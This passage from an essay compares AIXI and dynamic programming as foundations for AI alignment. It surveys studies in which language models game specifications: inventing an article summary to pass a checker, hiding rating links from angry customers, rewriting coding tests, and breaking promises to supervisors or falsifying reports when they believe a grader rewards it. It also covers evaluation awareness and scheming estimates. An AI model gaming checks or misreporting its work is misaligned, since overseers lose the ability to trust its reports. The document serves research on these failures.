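| A policy network trained with REINFORCE or PPO | Learned probabilities of actions | It has learned anything that went along with reward in training |

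The ideal model is therefore a better guide to planners than to simple policy networks. Language models are hard to place in this table because developers train them with methods like PPO and GRPO, but they can also reason at length before acting, and that reasoning can include a plan for getting a high score.

### Specification gaming has become easy to find

*Specification gaming* means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for it in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. An automatic program checked only whether every task had an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the program and then invented a summary of an article that did not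 exist. In another setting, a customer service agent could avoid bad ratings by withholding the rating link from angry customers.

Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. To see whether reinforcement learning was responsible, Nishimura-Gasparian and his colleagues compared four pairs of open models, before and after training that rewarded successful reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Averaged across models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings, which most resembled the training tasks, and by 43% in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the models from before the training sometimes couldn't get far enough to cheat.

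More recent models still do this. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which METR, a testing organization, detected cheating at a higher rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested the same way.

All of this can happen without a model pursuing reward. A model that has learned to fill in every answer may do so out of habit, just as the robot in the corridor goes right. To find out whether a model is acting out of habit or pursuing reward, researchers need to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

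### Do language models pursue their graders?

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the two styles were swapped. If both copies write in the style the users prefer, the model gives more weight to the users' preference. If both write in the style the grader rewards, the model is *reward-seeking* in this study's sense. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate.

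The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right one, though it did less well with a model trained to please users. They then applied it to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at four stages of its training, all before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to favour the grader grew during training, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little.

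They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
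|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could falsify a report. In one published example, the late model recalled that the leadership treats broken promises as serious failures, considered what the grader would pass, and broke its promise.

This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused for good moral reasons, and he took this as a sign that capable models are less likely to misread badly specified goals. He is probably right that they are less likely to misunderstand what people want, but the late o3 model understood what the leadership wanted and did something else.

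Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained versions of two open models that learned to pass coding tests by changing the tests. In simple coding tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the ways these models had learned to cheat, so the models had probably learned something more general than those methods.

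The study's o3 results come from a single training run, and most of its tasks were short. Training on false documents might also have other effects on a model. The method compares only the authorities that the researchers chose, so something else could influence the model more than any of them. It also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that values it as a way to get something else. The results don't settle Turner's original claim that models would not come to value the reward signal itself as their main goal.

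### What models write about being graded

Models also write about graders in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, studies reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the story of a task. During the same o3 training run, this reasoning became more common in tests of both alignment and ability. In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because in one test reasoning about oversight increased while total length stayed about the same.

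More of this reasoning did not always mean worse behaviour. In several tests the rate of bad actions stayed high, and successful cheating remained very rare in the training tasks. The sceptical online essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions how much the published transcripts show. Its caution is justified because a model that mentions a reward may only be repeating how people write about AI.

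Safety training between the late checkpoint and the released o3 had mixed results. In a test where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test with an impossible coding task, the reasoning fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, where a high score would lead to restrictions on the model, both the reasoning and the bad actions became more common. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the reasoning dropped in the first test because the model's motives changed or because it stopped writing them down.

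Evidence from inside the models helps with this problem. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Unlike the robot in the corridor, which succeeds without representing reward, this model was using a representation of its grader.

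### The same reward can teach different things

In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model that learned to cheat in realistic training tasks could begin to misbehave in other ways. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite this work as evidence that badly designed rewards can lead to sabotage and deception elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3's training checkpoints and found no such behaviour.

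*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the effect. Models misbehaved more on other tests once they began to cheat, while models that never learned to cheat showed no such increase. But the effect nearly disappeared when the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. These models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated. Using invented documents to teach a model beforehand that cheating was acceptable did not prevent the effect, even though the model expressed that belief when asked.

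What these models learned depended on how the training prompt presented the cheating, as well as on the reward. The same cheating earned the same reward, so someone who looked only at the reward function would expect the models to learn the same goal.

### Was the theory at fault?

Alignment researchers were right to expect specification gaming. Sutton and Barto warned that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. That warning applies even if the program isn't an optimal agent. Any process that strengthens high-scoring behaviour will also strengthen a way of scoring well without doing the intended task, if the model finds one, whether or not a high score is the model's goal.

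Researchers who inferred a model's goal from its reward function alone were wrong. That inference fails in CoinRun, where the agents did not fully learn the goal they were rewarded for, and in the inoculation experiments, where the reward did not determine how the models behaved more broadly. It also made reward-seeking seem true by definition, when it is a property that researchers can measure and training can increase. People who concluded from Turner's argument that trained models would simply ignore reward made the opposite mistake, and the late o3 checkpoint is evidence against their view.

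The theorems are still correct. Turner and colleagues proved what they said about optimal policies, and Cohen and colleagues listed their assumptions. The weak step was expecting learned policies to be similar enough to optimal ones for the conclusions to carry over. Researchers who used Q-learning with neural networks also went beyond their theorems, but they could run the program and see whether it worked. Nobody could run a future superintelligent agent to check whether a theorem about power applied to it, so a mistaken assumption could last much longer.

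The history of the field made that assumption easy to miss. Thorndike saw a reward as something that strengthened the behaviour before it, which is close to Turner's account of a training step, while for Bellman it was the quantity a decision-maker was trying to maximize. After 1989, reinforcement learning researchers used one word for both. The difference hardly matters for a table covered by Watkins and Dayan's theorem, but when a large network has limited experience, researchers have to find out what the rewards have strengthened.

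## Does the history of dynamic programming support a bet on AIXI?

A theory can be useful even if nobody ever runs it. Several alignment researchers argued this in the 2010s. They reasoned that if you couldn't write a program that solves your problem even with unlimited computing power, you are missing a concept, and a faster computer won't help. A practical program would probably need that concept too, and working out the ideal solution is one way to find it.

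The argument comes from *agent foundations*, mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how ideal ones would reason. Its supporters pursue this research as a route to AI alignment. Nate Soares made the argument in a 2015 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### What Shannon knew and Poe didn't

Soares's main example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside it, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He argued that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other".

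In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play chess perfectly by following every legal continuation to the end of the game and working backward from the results. No computer could finish this search, because there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games. IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, and programmers needed new ideas along the way, such as a method for skipping moves that can't affect the choice. But Deep Blue still searched a tree of moves. Poe could not have started writing such a program because he didn't have the idea of a search tree.

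Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls this way of working *unbounded analysis*. He argues that it also exposes empty definitions. For example, a philosopher could describe a program that always plays the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and use a Greek letter for that quantity. Anyone who tried to write the program would find that the philosopher hadn't explained how to calculate it.

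AIXI passes the test for one problem, earning as much reward as possible in an unknown world. According to Soares, DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Legg's thesis on this theory as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI. But Soares was more interested in a problem that AIXI doesn't solve, how to make a computer the size of Jupiter produce as much diamond as possible. AIXI can run each program in its mixture and read off the predicted reward, but it never looks inside the program. If the reward comes from a box that measures diamond, the best plan may be to break open the box. A real diamond maker would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep track of them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program this on a computer of any size.

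His essay therefore treats AIXI as a finished example of an ideal solution and calls for new research on what it leaves out, which is a weaker endorsement than a bet on AIXI itself.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, admitted that practice had often come before theory, but argued that safety was a special case because mistakes could be catastrophic. To show why testing might not be enough, they described an experiment from 2002 in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program's design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It passed its test but would have failed in a room without them. They wanted designers to know exactly what problem a system was meant to solve, and why they could expect it to succeed,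 before relying on it.

### Infinite is different from very large

Critics of the chess analogy point out that Shannon's search is finite. Shannon also described a shorter search that stops after a few moves and judges the position by the balance of pieces. A machine of the time could have played passable chess this way, which was enough to prove Poe wrong. The Solomonoff prior, by contrast, needs infinite computation, and cutting it down enough for any computer to run removes most of what made it ideal.

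One critic divided the route from ignorance to a working program into stages. At first the solution might need infinite computation, then an absurd but finite amount, then a computer made from the whole universe, then one a few thousand times better than ours, and finally an ordinary one. Each stage might require as much insight as the one before. Shannon got through most of the stages in a single paper, while AIXI is still at the beginning.

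Defenders can reply that a finite procedure approaches Solomonoff's predictions. At step N, a computer runs every program of up to N bits for N steps, drops those that disagree with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Its predictions get closer to the ideal as N grows, but the computer can never show how close they are. Shannon's successors could measure their progress by playing games. Researchers can also test an approximation of AIXI on particular tasks, but the scores won't show how far it is from AIXI.

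### Bellman found the shortcut

Soares and Yudkowsky relied on the example of Shannon, and Soares also used probability theory and Alan Turing's theory of computation. Bellman's case needs a separate argument. Soares thought that researchers could have built neural networks without probability theory, but would have had no way to notice a prior that rules out the truth. The Bellman equation was similar in one respect, because it helped researchers understand why learned values exploded in Baird's example.

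But even before Bellman, a planner who knew the probabilities and had unlimited computing power could have listed every policy, calculated its expected return and chosen the best. For 100 states with two actions in each, that means 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. Policy iteration often finds the best one in a few rounds, each of which requires solving a system of 100 linear equations. Bellman and Howard made the exhaustive search unnecessary. AIXI is closer to that search than to their methods, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for it.

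Bellman and Kalaba's 1959 equation for optimal learning is the part of Bellman's work that most resembles AIXI, and it is a less encouraging precedent. Reinforcement learning made little use of it, so a bet on it in 1959 would have done much worse than a bet on the ordinary Bellman equation.

### How the two theories compare

| | Dynamic programming | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Can people solve small cases exactly? | Yes | No |
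| Who used it early on? | Military planners, then operations researchers and economists | Researchers studying AI theory and safety |
| What does it take for granted? | Known probabilities, a visible state and a given reward | A computable world, an agent outside that world and a given reward |
| Which practical success might it explain? | The pole balancer and TD learning | The ability of large neural networks to generalize |
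| What do people want from it? | Better decisions | Safer AI systems |

According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one advantage of MDPs is that each has an optimal policy that dynamic programming can find. AIXI's early users had no solved cases to check their work against, and no clients like the US Air Force, who would have complained if the theory didn't help.

AIXI's assumption about knowledge is more realistic than Bellman's, since real agents rarely know the probabilities, but its other assumptions are harder to drop. When Watkins dropped Bellman's requirement that the agent know the probabilities, the Bellman equation still described what the agent should learn. If alignment researchers drop AIXI's assumption that the reward is given, or that the agent is outside its world, they have to work out again what an ideal agent would do.

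The closest parallel with the 1980s is that AI again has successful methods that nobody can fully explain. In Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, the authors propose Solomonoff's theory as the explanation. Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and gives results in the same range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. What does it do to 0? Most people would guess 0, because the function seems to leave every number unchanged. But the formula

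x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

also fits all three results if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it turns 0 into 9. Altogether 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, and they are equally divided among the 19 possible answers. The data alone give no reason to prefer one answer. Nor does past success with simple formulas, because predicting which kind of function will come next is a problem of the same kind.

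A learner therefore has to start with some preference. Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring short programs, where a program can call on all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. This makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary, because the machine represents what the learner can already access. There is some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate this ideal, but Ebtekar and colleagues regard it as preliminary.

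If they are right, Solomonoff's theory could do for neural networks some of what Bellman's did for the pole balancer. But Watkins's explanation led to a new algorithm and a convergence proof within a few years, and the explanation based on Solomonoff's theory has not yet led to either for neural networks. It is also about prediction, the part of AIXI that already had the better guarantees, and a model that predicts well can still act on a bad goal.

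### A better solution to the wrong problem

Bellman's theory takes the reward as given, which did little harm when the aim was to win at backgammon. But suppose each repair at the factory releases solvent into a river and does 12 worth of damage to the neighbours, and the owner leaves this out of the rewards. The optimal policy under those rewards is to repair every Worn machine, which gives a Worn machine a value of 62.0. If the owner counted the damage, the same policy would be worth only about 33.6, and leaving the machine alone would be worth 40. The owner has therefore solved the equation perfectly but chosen the wrong policy, and a faster computer or a better approximation would only find that policy sooner.

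Alignment researchers ask which objective a system should have and which one it has after training. They can't answer either question with the Bellman equation or AIXI. Practitioners of dynamic programming wanted high scores, and they could use rough approximations because programs closer to the optimum usually scored better. A program closer to AIXI would earn more reward, but it might also be better at taking control of the reward. The success of Bellman's equation is therefore good evidence that theories of ideal agents can improve performance, but much weaker evidence that they can improve safety.

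Cole Wyeth, who worked with Hutter on reflective oracles, has a partial answer. He argues that the reward in AIXI is not essential and that a wide range of other goals could replace it. He concedes that choosing a goal that matches human values would amount to solving the alignment problem, but thinks AIXI at least separates the choice of goal from the problems of learning and planning. Soares's diamond example shows how much work remains on specifying the goal.

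### AIXI as common ground

Wyeth makes the fullest case for building on AIXI. His essay series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes it as a central paradigm for a field in which most groups have invented their own mathematics. Critics often say that AIXI fails because it is not part of its world or can't reason about improving itself. Wyeth wants them to prove exactly where it fails, much as complexity theorists prove theorems about the obstacles they meet. He first presented his replies as rebuttals of nearly every criticism, but later called that "a drastic overstatement" and said that many criticisms were roughly right but too informal.

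He also thinks AIXI could help theorists and machine learning researchers talk to each other. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth compares a pretrained neural network to AIXI's mixture of programs, since both make predictions that people can read without understanding what happens inside. He admits that the comparison is weaker for planning, because developers then train the network with rewards, which produces a policy but doesn't reveal any explicit plan.

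A commenter objected that AIXI can't address whether a trained system has the goal its designers intended, because the theory specifies the agent's goal in advance. Wyeth replied that AIXI also has to learn where its rewards come from. A bad prior could make it keep a false belief about this, and its behaviour might then look much like goal misgeneralization. He also suspects, like one of Turner's critics, that training on enough different tasks will produce systems that pursue reward in general. The o3 experiments give this some support, but they don't show that trained models become more like AIXI in other ways.

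In July 2026 Wyeth and others announced AIXI Labs, a non-profit that plans to develop safeguards for variants of AIXI and then adapt them to agents built on language models. It does not intend to train language models to be more like AIXI. One reader objected that its theory solves the wrong problem, because people use rewards to signal what they want, and developers choose training methods partly for how well they convey that signal. An agent that cares only about the reward ignores what people meant by it. AIXI Labs recognizes this problem, and describes its central question as how to teach an agent to act on people's behalf without letting it corrupt the teaching. But it is easier to derive this failure from AIXI than to derive a way to prevent it.

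Vanessa Kosoy also starts from AIXI, but wants to replace more of it. Her *learning-theoretic agenda* aims at a mathematical theory of agents strong enough to support an AI system with provable alignment. Kosoy calls AIXI a simplistic model and lists what is missing from it:

- limits on computing power
- guarantees about how well the agent does in a particular environment
- goals that concern things the agent can't observe directly
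- an agent that does not treat its own viewpoint as the centre of the universe
- a way to tell which real systems are agents and what they want

On computing power, Kosoy is looking for something between Bellman's theory and AIXI. An agent can learn efficiently if it knows that its world is an MDP with few states, but a realistic world has far too many, which is Bellman's curse of dimensionality. AIXI avoids listing states by describing worlds as programs, but some programs run forever. Kosoy wants a language that can describe a complicated world by its parts and still let an agent calculate a good policy. If she succeeds, researchers would have the small solvable cases that AIXI lacks. In 2023 she was fairly optimistic about solving alignment, although most of the work remained and she could not say whether a solution would come in time.

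### Where is the bridge to real systems?

In 2017, Daniel Dewey gave only about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI systems. Dewey was then leading technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI, and had earlier written about AIXI-like agents that learn what people value. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that nobody should trust an advanced AI system without some account of why it was safe.

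Dewey's main reason was the lack of close precedents. He had found no example of a complete theory of ideal reasoning that helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, and he gave particular weight to AIXI and Solomonoff's theory. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was much less than MIRI hoped for. Few AI researchers supported the programme, and outside reviewers of five MIRI papers thought the papers had little potential to reduce risk.

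Soares replied that AIXI had limited influence partly because it combined ideas the field already had, such as tree search and a preference for simple explanations. He considered Bayes's and Shannon's work better examples of useful theory. This is a fair defence of theory in general, but in making it he concedes much of Dewey's point about AIXI.

The argument stemmed from a disagreement about how precise alignment has to be. Soares compared early design mistakes to the 1970s decision in the programming language C to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That decision looked minor but still causes security flaws. Kosoy similarly thinks that alignment is a small target, and that people will probably miss it if they don't understand every part of an agent. Dewey drew on the researcher Paul Christiano's view that a wide range of behaviour around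 the target is good enough. A system with only a rough idea of what people want could still know that it should ask them and not manipulate them. If Christiano is right, developers can start with an imperfect system and correct it, and an exact theory matters much less.

Dewey expected more from training systems on human reasoning and feedback. Developers later trained language models on human text and people's preferences, which is much closer to his alternative than to AIXI. His forecast of what would be practical was good, but it doesn't show whether the resulting systems are safe enough.

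Eight years later, people were still complaining about the missing bridge. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) described such work as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and said it was hard to see how experiments would help at his stage. A reader, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory and said it had persistently failed to make testable predictions about current or near-future systems. Altair answered that he wanted such predictions, but that after about three years of work he had no finished theory to test.

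Wyeth had expected language models to be reasonably good, without further training, at predicting sequences drawn from Solomonoff's distribution, and an experiment apparently confirmed this. Peter Bloem found that training a model first on similar artificial sequences improved its predictions of text. Wyeth called the connection very loose. This is still a real test of the idea and the kind of evidence that Dewey had found missing, though it concerns the models' abilities rather than their safety.

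### What can one success show?

Dynamic programming shows that an idealized theory can shape a practical field decades later, but not how often this happens. If mathematicians of the 1950s had proposed 1,000 such theories, someone looking for an encouraging example would find one whether 500 had succeeded or only ten. To estimate the rate, historians would need a list of theories drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

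A critic in the discussion of Altair's essay raised this objection against the usual examples, including Turing and Einstein. Another participant replied that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a few theoretical successes account for a large share of scientific progress. A small chance of a large benefit can justify some research. Dewey drew the same conclusion from his 10%, and wanted MIRI's theoretical work to continue at about its existing size because few others were doing it. The history of dynamic programming supports that kind of bet, but not relying on AIXI in place of methods that developers can test now.

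Several developments would suggest that AIXI is following Bellman's path:

- Researchers find a restricted version that a computer can solve exactly and that still includes an unknown world and irreversible mistakes.
- The theory predicts how a model will behave after training, engineers expect something else, and the theory turns out to be right.
- Someone derives a practical method from it, as Watkins derived Q-learning from the optimality equation.
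- Developers with no attachment to AIXI adopt the method because it makes their systems safer.

Wyeth's test with language models is a first step towards the kind of prediction on this list. The community around the theory is growing, with regular meetings and a fellowship programme, but AIXI Labs has a core team of only three, including Hutter and Wyeth. More researchers and theorems would not by themselves be a sign of practical use. The evidence would count against AIXI if versions that people can run kept losing its useful properties, as the agent that Veness and his colleagues built in 2009 lost its built-in exploration.

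## Could the payoff come in time?

Watkins's thesis came 32 years after Bellman's 1957 book, TD-Gammon about 35 years after it, and DQN 56 to 58 years after it. Alignment researchers who hope for a similar payoff from AIXI may have much less time, because some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

### How long was the lag?

It depends on what counts as the theory and what counts as a payoff.

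| Theory | Payoff | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Multistage decisions at RAND, 1949 | A usable rule for the gold-mining problem, 1951 | 2 |
| Bellman's book, 1957 | Q-learning, 1989 | 32 |
| Bellman's book, 1957 | TD-Gammon, about 1992 | 35 |
| Bellman's book, 1957 | DQN, 2013 and 2015 | 56 to 58 |
| Bellman and Kalaba's equation for optimal learning, 1959 | No large practical success | 67 so far |
| AIXI, 2000 | An approximation that plays Pac-Man, 2009 | 9 |
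| AIXI, 2000 | Ring and Orseau's warning about wireheading, 2011 | 11 |
| AIXI, 2000 | A safer deployed system | 26 so far |

TD-Gammon is a doubtful example of a payoff from dynamic programming, since Tesauro could have built it without Bellman's work. If a warning counts as a payoff, AIXI's payoff came sooner than dynamic programming's did in AI.

AIXI is now 26 years old, the age dynamic programming reached in 1983. That year Barto, Sutton and Anderson published a pole balancer they had built without dynamic programming. Anyone judging dynamic programming by its use in AI might have dismissed it then, six years before Q-learning. But operations researchers and economists were already using it, and AIXI has no comparable users. If the relevant theory is Solomonoff's prior, from 1964, it is 62 years old, which is older than dynamic programming was when DQN appeared.

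### Why it took so long

Slow computers explain only part of the delay. If the pole-balancing problem is divided into 162 states with two actions each, Q-learning needs a table of only 324 numbers, which a 1960s computer could have stored and updated. Slow hardware therefore didn't delay Q-learning, though it did delay TD-Gammon and DQN. Faster computers do little for the exact forms of AIXI. AIXItl's running time doubles with each extra bit of program length, so a computer a trillion times faster could handle programs only about 40 bits (five characters of text) longer in the same time.

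The separation between disciplines has mostly disappeared. Samuel and Bellman apparently never cited each other, whereas Legg and Hutter work at DeepMind alongside people who build large models. Researchers have also been trying to turn AIXI into something practical since at least 2009, while few AI researchers studied trial-and-error learning in the 1970s.

Dynamic programming's history is less encouraging for AIXI than it sounds. Watkins found Q-learning about two years after he opened Bellman and Dreyfus's book. AIXI's researchers have known their theory for decades, and they still lack a version that a computer can run without losing what made it ideal. Dynamic programming never had that obstacle, so we can't use its history to estimate how long removing it will take.

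The wait looks shorter if we count from when a working system appeared. Watkins went looking for a theory because he had read about an algorithm that worked, and his thesis came only six years after the pole-balancing paper. If we count from InstructGPT in 2022 for language models, six years would end in 2028. One case is far too little for a forecast, but it suggests that an old theory can become useful quickly once there is a working system for it to explain.

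### Two forecasts of different things

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

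Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They conclude that AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then extended several recent trends, most of which lead to a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

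METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and don't yet know why their model was wrong. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has also revised its forecasts before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding, a narrower milestone, about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

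The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a broader milestone. Its panel considered a commercial system that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The median date among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, was 2047.

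Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A company could replace its AI researchers long before AI outperformed professionals in every other office job at an acceptable price. But the two groups also disagree about when highly capable AI will arrive. AI that beat top experts at virtually everything would be at least as capable as the panel's system, and Lifland and colleagues give it at least a 35% chance before 2028. The panel's figures imply only about a 20% chance that its system will exist by 2039.

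The panel answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate, and it has tended to underestimate AI progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened in November 2026. The experts surveyed this spring also expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year, and a model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. This record is a good reason to expect earlier dates than the panel's, but it doesn't establish 2027.

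If the panel's median is right, AIXI will be 50 years old when the milestone arrives. Dynamic programming turned 50 in 2007, after Q-learning and TD-Gammon but before DQN. If the milestone arrives in 2027 instead, AIXI's supporters have about a year to make the theory pay off, though AI itself might speed up their work.

### Can AI shorten the wait?

The Millennium Prize Problem was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved it with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A system that can do this could presumably settle many open questions about AIXI's variants.

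Faster proofs would not have brought Q-learning about much sooner. An AI might have completed Watkins's convergence proof in days instead of three years, but Sutton was already using Q-learning during those years. The long delay was the thirty years before anyone had a theorem to prove. AI could have helped then, because a language model trained on both control theory and psychology would not have needed a lucky visit to a company library to connect them.

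AI agents can also do experimental alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and leaking private information. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model, and used the scores to plan its next attempt. Each team had up to 48 hours. On all ten problems, the team's highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

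For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the problems, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

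The agents mostly used published methods. For power-seeking, 95% of their proposals used training on preferences, usually DPO. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues made two more agents reject unoriginal proposals, the winning method for power-seeking did much better in a separate audit, but the one for sycophancy did worse. In 1985, agents like these would probably have adjusted the actor and the critic to keep the pole up longer, but nothing in the score would have led them to investigate what the critic was computing.

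### Choosing what to work on

Someone has to decide which theory deserves the effort, and models seem to be weaker at this. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements and score them again. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers were confident and one proposal scored clearly higher. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it in 60% of pairs (about 55), compared with 50% (46) for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

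With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Researchers find the task hard too, and agreed only an estimated 53% of the time before their discussions. All the proposals were for experiments, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model could spot a promising theory.

Models have trouble proposing research too. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), six models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature up to 2025. The proposals covered the same tasks and general methods as the papers researchers published in 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. A 1985 proposal to explain the pole balancer with a 1962 book would have done badly on a test like this, because almost nobody published on that the following year. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas found in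 no human paper, so most of the unusual ideas were probably weak.

### A correct proof of the wrong thing

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *crisp* tasks from *fuzzy* ones. Proving a theorem is crisp because anyone can check the result, while deciding what an experiment implies about a model's safety is fuzzy because experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment is systematically wrong, because training an AI on that judgment teaches it to make mistakes that people don't notice.

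Finding the right definition is a fuzzy task. A proof checker would have accepted Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter used a do-nothing agent to show that the property was worthless as a standard. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann hypothesis said and why they wanted a proof. Alignment researchers have no such statement to prove and would first have to define what it means for an agent to act on people's behalf. Lean can't check whether that definition is right.

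AI could still help researchers find bad definitions sooner. Leike and Hutter's result is itself a theorem, and a good prover could routinely look for a useless agent that satisfies each new definition. This would catch definitions that are too weak in a way someone has thought to test, but not those that rule out useless agents and still miss what people care about. An AI prover could have helped Turner prove his power-seeking theorems in far fewer hours. The work would still have been misdirected, because the prover wouldn't have shown that trained networks differ from the optimal policies in those theorems.

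Combining many results is also fuzzy. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten studies each give a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1, a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, that there is still a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that the studies are uninformative if it is. The probability of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI system do all the research. In most sciences, later experiments would expose the mistake, but here developers might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

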